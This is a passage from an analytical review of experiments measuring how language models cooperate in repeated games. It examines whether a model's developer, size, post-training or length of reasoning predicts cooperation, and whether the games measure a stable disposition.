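| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 | 52 |
| GPT-5.3* | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | 35.0 | 5.9 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 31 |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 62 |
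| Gemini 3 Pro* | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 27 |
| **Others** | | | | |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4 | 70.7 | 7.4 | 62 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 47 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 | 46 |
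| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 37 |

Affonso sorts the models by how they respond to a partner's last move. "Strict reciprocators", which include all the Claude models, usually cooperate after help and rarely after harm. "Grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Flash, almost never cooperate after harm. The two groups are close, and GPT-4.1 meets the definition of a grudge-holder although Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly defect whatever the partner does. Most of the remaining models reciprocate more weakly.

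LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperates more often after harm than after help, so a partner could exploit it by defecting. The same model almost always cooperated with copies of itself in three of the four games that Liu and colleagues ran with reasoning and a short visible history. The two experiments differ in partners, payoffs and instructions, so a cooperation rate from one doesn't carry over to the other.

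The models also differed in how often they cooperated in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of final rounds, far more often than people typically do, while Sonnet 4.5 fell to 32 per cent.

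Affonso suggests that these three Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply the reasoning that favours defecting in the final round. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round ten, the final round, as in round nine. The rates at which it cooperated after being helped and after being harmed would produce that result if about six in ten partners had cooperated in round nine and the model treated the final round like any other. The result therefore fits ordinary reciprocity as well as it fits valuing cooperation for its own sake.

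### Is the developer the strongest predictor?

Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation does, and cites a supplementary table. The table gives averages and ranges for each developer but does not compare the four explanations. Some of its averages also differ from those calculated from the rates for individual models. For example, the six Anthropic rates average 60 per cent, but the table gives 55.

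In a rough calculation from the published rates, differences between the seven developers account for about 40 per cent of the variance among the 25 models. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Separating the nine larger commercial models from the other 16 accounts for 36 per cent, whereas a random split into two groups would account for only about 4 per cent. The developer is therefore not clearly a better predictor than the product tier, although the two tiers also faced different partners.

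Knowing the developer helps predict a model's cooperation mainly for Anthropic, whose four larger models fall within 2.5 points of each other. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8. Affonso found a similar contrast in the wording of the models' reasoning. The text from Anthropic's models was distinctive, while each OpenAI model Affonso scored wrote more like another developer's models than like OpenAI's.

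*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) includes an analysis of variance covering five models, five languages and ten payoff scales, each of which multiplies all the payoffs by a single number. The choice of model accounts for 45.4 per cent of the variance and the language for 1.5 per cent. Another 17 per cent comes from models responding differently to language, and 18 per cent from models responding differently to scale. In English, one model's cooperation rate varied by 85.5 percentage points across the ten scales. Each model has its own size, generation and developer, so the 45.4 per cent combines the effects of all three.

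Models of similar size from different developers also cooperate at different rates. In *M-CARE* (2026), Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated in every round of ten matches, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 71 per cent of the time. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen always cooperated, while Phi cooperated in 28 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing ones. People cooperated more with a fixed partner (56 per cent) than with changing ones (28.5 per cent). Size alone therefore cannot explain cooperation, but testing one model per developer does not show whether a developer's models consistently behave alike.

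### Larger and smaller models from one developer

Affonso's best-known evidence that size affects cooperation is the gap between Anthropic's models. The small Haiku model cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, with or without reasoning, while the Sonnet and Opus models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time. Affonso interprets this difference between product tiers as cooperation rising with capacity.

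Part of the gap probably arises because Haiku's partners cooperated less often. Haiku's partner had just cooperated in half of its rounds, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.6. Applying each model's cooperation rates after being helped and after being harmed to those partners gives overall cooperation of about 37 per cent for Haiku and 68 per cent for Opus. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku's rate would be about 51 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 31 points to 17. This is only an approximation, because a model's own behaviour affects how its partner plays. The remaining gap comes from how often each model cooperated after being helped, which was 69 per cent for Haiku and 93 per cent for Opus.

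*M-CARE* found a much smaller gap between Anthropic's tiers, with cooperation rates of about 95 per cent for Haiku and 100 per cent for Sonnet. Rates this high left little room for a difference.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family gives better evidence because it has three tiers in one generation. The cooperation rate was 15.1 per cent for Nano, 38.5 for Mini and 53.7 for the full-size model. The comparison between Nano and Mini is more reliable than those with the full-size model, because Nano and Mini faced the same set of opponents. Mini cooperated nearly twice as often as Nano after being helped, and about as often as Nano after being harmed. GPT-5 Mini also cooperated slightly more than GPT-5 Nano, at 6.3 per cent against 1.5.

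Affonso also compares GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, with GPT-5 Mini and attributes the difference to size within a generation. Different partners explain little of this gap, because GPT-5 Mini rarely cooperated even after being helped. But GPT-5.4 was released later than GPT-5 Mini. The previous full-size release, GPT-5.3, cooperated only 23 per cent of the time, 25 points less than GPT-5.4.

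Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time and the larger Gemini 3 Pro 56.2 per cent, so there is no sign of a tier effect between them. The models with published sizes show no upward trend either, though each comes from a different developer. Ministral (14 billion parameters) cooperated 37.5 per cent of the time, LLaMA 3.3 (70 billion) 19.9 per cent and DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) 31.0 per cent.

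### Did OpenAI's models become less cooperative?

Affonso reports that cooperation at OpenAI fell steadily over the generations, from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent. The series runs through GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. It therefore moves from Mini to Nano within a generation and counts the drop between tiers as part of the decline over time. Separating the tiers gives a different picture:

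| Tier | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | – | 15.1 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Mini | 50.3 | 38.5 | 6.3 | – | – |
| Full-size | – | 53.7 | – | 23.0 | 48.4 |

Cooperation fell eightfold in the Mini models, not 33-fold as Affonso reports. A company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see the rate of defection rise from about 50 to 94 per cent, a little under double, rather than the 33-fold increase Affonso warns of. Among the full-size models, cooperation fell and then mostly recovered.

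The Mini models differ in training as well as generation. OpenAI built GPT-5 Mini and Nano as reasoning models, unlike their predecessors, although Affonso's catalogue lists both as non-thinking. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated far more than OpenAI's reasoning model o1, so reasoning training may account for some of the decline.

The evidence for Google's increase is more consistent, because the three Flash models are in the same tier and faced the same set of opponents. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. Cooperation fell between the Pro models, from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each Pro model had only about 60 trials, so their 95 per cent confidence intervals nearly touch (47 to 65 and 26 to 46).

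These differences are between particular releases, and neither company's models show a consistent trend across the whole range. The opposite trends that Leng and Yuan found for GPT and LLaMA may have a similar explanation.

### What post-training does

Affonso attributes the differences between developers mainly to post-training, but commercial developers rarely release the model from before that stage. Open-weight models allow a more direct test. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of each of seven models: the base model, a version trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a version also trained on preferences or rewards. All three versions have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the differences between them.

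Copies of each version played 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The prompt told them that another round was 99 per cent likely and that they should maximise their long-run points. The table gives average cooperation rates in five games where all players have the same options and payoffs.

| Game | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
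| Restraint in using a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joining a project that needs several people | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Post-training lowered average cooperation in all five games, mostly at the first stage. If training on human feedback made models kinder, we might expect cooperation to rise instead. The post-trained models were more cooperative in one respect, claiming more than the base models in the traveller's dilemma, where higher claims are better for both players.

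The base models' cooperation may not have reflected concern for others. Their average cooperation rate stayed between 53 and 54 per cent when the benefit to the two others fell from 2.4 times the donor's cost to 1.1 times. Random choice would give a rate of about 50 per cent whatever the payoffs were. The base models weren't choosing purely at random, because their rates in several other games are far from 50 per cent, but a preference for one option's label or position could also produce high cooperation. Some of the decline may therefore come from post-trained models responding more to the payoffs.

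Cooperation also depends on the length of the game. When Liu, Du and colleagues raised the visible history from two rounds to 40, average cooperation across six games fell by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the later training. In single decisions, training on preferences or rewards raised public goods contributions by nearly 9 points over supervised fine-tuning alone, but in repeated play it made almost no difference. A developer that tested only single decisions could conclude that this training had made its model more cooperative in general.

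Further training can also have the opposite effect. In a seven-stage series built on Qwen3, a stage that rewarded the model for following instructions raised average cooperation in both single and repeated games. Different kinds of post-training can therefore affect cooperation differently.

There is some evidence that models already tend to cooperate before post-training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a single small model, Llama 3 8B, and concluded that instruction tuning adjusts the late surge towards cooperation but does not create it.

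Six of the seven models in *Coopshift* have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the other has 1.7 billion, so the study cannot show whether post-training affects large models differently. Three of the models combine one organisation's base model with another's post-training. Researchers could extend this design by giving the same base model the post-training of two developers, which none of the studies here does. Any difference in cooperation between the two versions would have to come from post-training, because the base model's data and architecture would be the same.

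### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, as *MoECollab* (2025) explains with Mixtral as an example. A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes: its total number of parameters and the number it uses for each token.

Several of the comparisons by size are complicated by models that use only some of their parameters for each token. GPT-OSS 120B uses about 5 billion per token, fewer than Mistral 7B. Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick both use 17 billion. If size is measured by parameters used per token, it cannot explain why these two models make different offers in the dictator game.

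Architecture alone does not determine whether a model cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues ran without reasoning and with 80 visible rounds, the dense Gemma 3 12B and the mixture-of-experts Llama 4 Scout always cooperated, while GPT-OSS 20B, also a mixture of experts, cooperated 25 per cent of the time. The models come from different developers, so this is not a controlled comparison, and none of these studies provides one. Alibaba's Qwen3 would allow a closer test, because it includes a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters each.

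## Do models that reason at length cooperate less?

In several experiments, reasoning models, which write many more tokens before they answer, cooperated much less than ordinary models. But most of these comparisons also differed in ways other than the amount of reasoning, and there are good arguments for expecting longer reasoning to either increase or reduce cooperation.

### Why reasoning could raise or lower cooperation

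Take the earlier public goods game, with four players, 10 points each and a pot that the experimenter doubles. If you put in 1 point, the pot grows by 2 and every player gets 0.5 back. You lose 0.5 points overall, while the other three gain 1.5 between them:

your payoff = 10 − your contribution + 0.5 × everyone's contributions

In a single round, a player who cares only about its own points should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. Working this out takes a few steps, so a model that answers immediately might miss it.

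Reasoning can help a player achieve a goal, but it doesn't determine the goal, so the same steps lead to a different answer if the player has a different goal. Suppose a player gives every other player's payoff a weight of *w*. A contributed point is then worth 0.5 + 1.5*w* to that player, who should contribute if *w* is above one third. A player who wants the highest total should contribute everything, since each contributed point becomes 2.

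Even a selfish player may earn more by cooperating if the game continues, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other three players contribute everything until somebody holds back, and nothing after that. If another round follows with probability *p*, contributing every time earns 20/(1 − *p*) points on average. Holding back earns 25 now and 10 in each later round, or 25 + 10*p*/(1 − *p*) on average. Contributing earns at least as much when *p* is one third or more. At *p* = 0.8, contributing earns 100 points and holding back earns 65.

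In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium (where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy), repeating the game can sustain that outcome when another round is likely enough. But defecting in every round also remains an equilibrium, so a model that reasons perfectly could settle on either, depending on what it expects the others to do.

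### Prompting GPT-4o to reason

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. They called this pattern "spontaneous giving and calculated greed", and researchers still debate their interpretation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado looked for the same pattern in AI.

GPT-4o played a single round of the four-player game, in which each player had 100 points and chose between contributing all of them and none. It contributed in 96 of 100 runs. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation fell by about 60 per cent. With 15 steps, it contributed in 33 of 100 runs.

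This is good evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation, because the model's size and training stayed the same. Random answers can't explain the result either, because they would give a rate of about 50 per cent, which is outside the 95 per cent confidence interval of about 25 to 43 per cent for 33 runs out of 100.

One of the reasoning chains suggests that GPT-4o may cooperate less when it reasons at length because it adopts self-interest as a goal. It clarified the objective, then worked out and compared the consequences of each option. Its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The prompt had not given it any goal, so GPT-4o apparently added this one itself. Researchers could test this by telling the model to maximise the group's total and checking whether longer reasoning then raises contributions.

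Li and Shirado also showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This lowered cooperation by about 58 per cent. This result is weaker evidence, because asking the model to reconsider may imply that its first answer was wrong, and that answer was nearly always to contribute.

### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running each game 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives double. The table shows the percentage of points dictators gave away and the percentage cooperation rates in the other two games.

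| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every comparison, but only the Claude row compares a model with itself, and the falls there were just 4 and 6 percentage points. The large falls come from OpenAI and Google, where the two models in each pair are separate products. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated, so there was little room for a decrease.

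Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share much of their training because their release dates are close. That may be true, but o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and OpenAI has published neither model's size. Reasoning training also changes a model's parameters, so o1 might behave differently from GPT-4o even if it answered without reasoning first.

Three more games tested whether models would give up points to punish others. In the ultimatum game, the model named the smallest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, after giving points to a partner who gave nothing, the model could spend 6 points to remove 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it could do the same to someone who had taken points from another player.

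OpenAI's o1 punished less often than GPT-4o. It did so in 4 per cent of runs of the second-party game, compared with GPT-4o's 13 per cent, and in 59 per cent of runs of the third-party game, compared with 98 per cent. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its ordinary one. But DeepSeek R1 demanded 22 per cent of the pot in the ultimatum game, compared with V3's 10 per cent, and punished in every run of the third-party game. R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, but selfishness alone doesn't describe its behaviour, because a purely selfish player would never give up points, as R1 did, to punish somebody it expects not to meet again.

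### Reasoning models in mixed groups

To see how the two kinds of model affect each other, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran each mix 100 times. In the evenly mixed groups, GPT-4o began by contributing 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. If the models started at those rates in every group, their expected first-round earnings would be:

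| Group | Each GPT-4o | Each o1 | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 780 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 705 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 630 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 555 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 480 |

Replacing one GPT-4o with o1 always raises that player's score by 37.5 points and lowers the group's total by 75. A company that compared the two models within a mixed group would prefer o1, although a group of only o1 players earns the least.

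The actual games followed this pattern. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. The models also influenced each other, as GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more. In the evenly mixed groups, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50 per cent.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures appear to be the group's gain beyond the points it was given, and the maximum gain is 4,000. If so, each GPT-4o player finished with about 1,980 points in total and each o1 player with about 1,190, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures.

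The experiment provides little evidence about foresight. The prompts described the previous round and stated that future interaction was uncertain, but they didn't give the number of remaining rounds or a probability that a model could use to calculate the value of future cooperation.

### A public goods game with rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, tested whether models would spend tokens to enforce cooperation in a longer game. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't, then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

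Agents received another 20 tokens each round. In the group with sanctions, they could spend 1 token to give another agent 1 token or take 3 away, and they kept whatever they didn't spend. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed fully and nobody punished, compared with 40 if nobody contributed or punished. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the giver, so free-riding was more tempting than in the four-player game.

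In the table, a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer counts as free-riding. An asterisk marks a model with only one run; the others had five.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
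| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and 93 per cent of them chose the group with sanctions by the end.

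Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four types of behaviour. The four ordinary models were "increasingly cooperative". The model o1-mini was "increasingly defecting", and its contributions eventually collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change" and kept contributing about half its tokens. The "unstable" models, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. The claim that reasoning models become free-riders therefore fits o1-mini and o1-preview much better than o3-mini at medium effort, which never free-rode.

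People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens, including the one spent on it. This explains why GPT-4o Mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned less. Without punishment, its contributions would have produced about 49 tokens per agent, but it earned 41.4. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished. High contributions are therefore an incomplete measure of how well a group does.

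The models' explanations matched their choices. A classifier found cooperative arguments in the explanations for 92 per cent of contribution decisions by the increasingly cooperative agents and 28 per cent of those by the defecting agents. Both ordinary and reasoning models had to explain their decisions, so the experiment had no condition without reasoning. The explanations therefore can't show whether reasoning caused the difference.

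Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the payoffs for Llama and o1-mini, and described the game as a community project. Llama always contributed at least 86 per cent of its endowment, and o1-mini remained much less cooperative. The community framing lowered o1-mini's free-riding from 69 to 46 per cent, but they ran each variation only once.

All the reasoning models in this study came from OpenAI, so it can't show how other developers' reasoning models behave. Within the study, o3-mini's average contribution even rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. But there was only one high-effort run, and it had the most free-riding of the three settings, so this is weak evidence that longer reasoning increases cooperation.

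### Making cooperation pay

*CoopEval* begins with earlier reports that stronger reasoners cooperate less, but its own results differ. Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a trust game with simultaneous choices, and a three-player public goods game.

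In single rounds, all the newer models consistently defected, including Gemini without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train ordinary models on text from reasoning models, which might pass on the tendency to defect.

The researchers prompted every model to maximise its own points, so defection was the correct answer in a single round. They also added four mechanisms that can make cooperation earn more points. The study is therefore a better test of whether a model with a selfish goal recognises when to cooperate than of the models' unprompted preferences, which it tests poorly.

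Under repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. Under reputation, partners change every round, but players can see each other's records. A simple version of this shows only a partner's past games, while a detailed version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

A mediator is a third party that chooses for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma earns 2 points each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on a player's behalf if only that player delegates. If your partner delegates, you earn 2 by delegating and at most 1 by choosing for yourself. If your partner doesn't, the mediator defects for you, so you earn the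 same as if you had defected yourself.

A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. For example, they could agree that anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting would earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating would earn 2. Against a defector, defecting would earn 1 because the two payments cancel out, while cooperating would earn 0 + 2 = 2.

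The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0 per cent is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulation that gradually replaced lower-earning models with higher-earning ones.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
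|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, detailed record | 23% | – |
| Reputation, simple record | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection favoured cooperation when repetition, mediation or contracts made it profitable, but pushed out cooperative models when there was no such mechanism. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and strategic stability, and rarely about fairness. So reasoning about self-interest can lead to cooperation as well as defection.

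The results varied widely between games. When the games were repeated, the models achieved 77 per cent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89 per cent in the trust game, but only 33 per cent in the public goods game and 36 per cent in the traveller's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the latter two games, before they had seen another player defect.

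The models' response to the chance of another round also raises doubts about their foresight. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, raising that chance from 70 to 90 per cent made little difference. This is reasonable, because a 50 per cent chance is already enough to make cooperation worthwhile with a partner who never forgives a defection. Under simple reputation, however, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the chance rose, even though a good reputation should be worth more when another round is more likely.

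### Does reasoning itself make models selfish?

Comparisons within one model are the most useful here, because they hold size and usually training constant.

| Model and game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, public goods, 1 or 15 steps | 96% cooperation | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public goods, thinking off or on | 99% cooperation | 93% |
| o3-mini, public goods with sanctions, low or high effort | 46% of tokens contributed | 63% |
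| Gemini 3 Flash, single-round games, reasoning off or on | almost no cooperation | almost no cooperation |

The effect of reasoning evidently depends on the model and the situation. Gemini hardly cooperated without reasoning, so its result cannot rule out that reasoning reduces cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues added repetition or a mediator, Gemini's average payoffs with and without reasoning differed by only about 2 per cent of the possible gain. Payoffs also depend on the other players, so they are only indirect evidence of how often Gemini cooperated.

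Only *CoopEval* explicitly told models to maximise their own points, so that instruction cannot explain every decline in cooperation. Li and Shirado gave no such instruction, yet GPT-4o cooperated much less when it reasoned. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* didn't state a goal either, but they displayed each agent's cumulative payoff and asked for the "best strategy" when the agent chose a group, which a model could easily take to mean the strategy that earns it the most.

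Reasoning does not lead every model to defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in more than 90 per cent of runs with extended thinking on. In the city-block simulation by Li, Jia and Zhao, over half the actions of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as altruistic, although the prompts mentioned overall utility. In Affonso's experiments, turning on reasoning lowered cooperation by no more than 2 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

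Affonso's study doesn't report each of its most cooperative Claude models with reasoning both on and off, so their high cooperation rates don't show whether reasoning has an effect. The models might have cooperated even more without it. Liu and colleagues found that removing written reasoning often prevented cooperation from collapsing when models could see a long history. Leng and Yuan found that the effect of step-by-step reasoning varied between models.

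Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback teaches models to give generous answers, while reasoning techniques have roots in zero-sum games such as poker. The claim about feedback is plausible, but the link to poker is speculative. A simpler explanation is that reasoning training rewards correct answers, and textbooks treat defection as the correct answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma. None of these experiments tests either explanation. Researchers could test both by saving copies of a model throughout its reasoning training and giving each copy the same games, with and without a stated goal.

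### Separating reasoning from size

GPT-4o cooperated less when it wrote more reasoning steps, and size cannot explain that drop because its parameters didn't change. Size is harder to rule out when researchers compare a full-size ordinary model with a "mini" reasoning model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, GPT-4o Mini contributed slightly more than GPT-4o, so being in a smaller tier doesn't by itself explain o1-mini's low contributions. The reasoning model o1-preview contributed more than o1-mini, but it was run only once.

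Reasoning can also change how size appears to affect cooperation. In the experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the larger of two Llama 3 models cooperated much more than the smaller one when both answered immediately, but the gap almost disappeared when both reasoned before choosing.

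## Do these games measure a lasting disposition?

If a model has a lasting disposition to cooperate, it should choose similarly when the wording of a game changes but the incentives do not. Its choices in the game should also help predict what it does outside it. Researchers have tested both expectations, with mixed results.

### Changes that should make no difference

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested whether models respond to the units of the payoffs. Five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompts described a criminal interrogation and told each player to minimise its penalties. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This table shows your penalty at the original scale and after multiplying by 10:

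| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 → 20 | 10 → 100 |
| **You defect** | 0 → 0 | 6 → 60 |

If your partner cooperates, defecting saves you 2 at the original scale and 20 at the larger one. If your partner defects, the savings are 4 and 40. Defecting is therefore better for a selfish player at both scales.

The change shouldn't affect a player who cares about its partner either. Suppose a player gives its partner's penalty a weight of *w* and expects the partner to cooperate. The player should cooperate if 2 + 2*w* is less than 10*w*, which is true when *w* is above one quarter. When the penalties are ten times larger, 20 + 20*w* must be less than 100*w*, which gives the same threshold. Standard theory therefore predicts the same choices at every scale.

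All five models changed their behaviour. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales, averaged over five languages and two personas.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

When the researchers shuffled the scale labels, the ten estimates almost never ranged this widely, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences. The models also changed in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. The average across all five models varied by only 15 percentage points, which hides most of Grok's change.

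The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. Four of the five models responded most strongly to scale in English, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed between models. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then asked the models to maximise a reward, so comparisons with those languages mix the effect of language with that of a confusing instruction.

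Personas often had the opposite of the expected effect. Each agent was told either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Qwen and Grok still did, while Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, and GPT hardly responded to the persona.

One possible reason is that a "cooperative" suspect can mean one who helps the police, which is defecting in the usual version of the story. This wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed direction. The researchers suggest that models may handle small decimals differently because they are rare in training text. They also note that the persona and story stay the same when the penalties change, so a model that responds to the penalties as well as the persona and story might weigh them differently at each scale. Their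 experiment could not separate these explanations.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found even larger effects from a persona's format. They presented the same strategic persona in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time with the plain version and 23 per cent with the descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk changed cooperation by 3 to 19 points, less than persona format did for every model except DeepSeek.

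Playing against a copy often magnified the effect of the persona's wording. Switching GPT-5.2 from the plain to the descriptive persona changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed programs and 75 points against another GPT-5.2 agent. In the games between copies, both agents had the new wording, and each could respond to the other's changed behaviour. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but it shrank for DeepSeek. Many cooperation experiments use copies of one model, so they may exaggerate the importance of small differences in a prompt.

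Models may still have dispositions despite these results, since people's cooperation also varies with the situation. In the payoff-scaling experiment, Gemini's lowest cooperation rate at any scale was above the highest rates of Claude, GPT and Qwen, though only just in GPT's case. A researcher who tested only one scale could have ranked Grok first or last, depending on the scale. Testing several scales and wordings shows which rankings are stable.

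### Recognising a famous game

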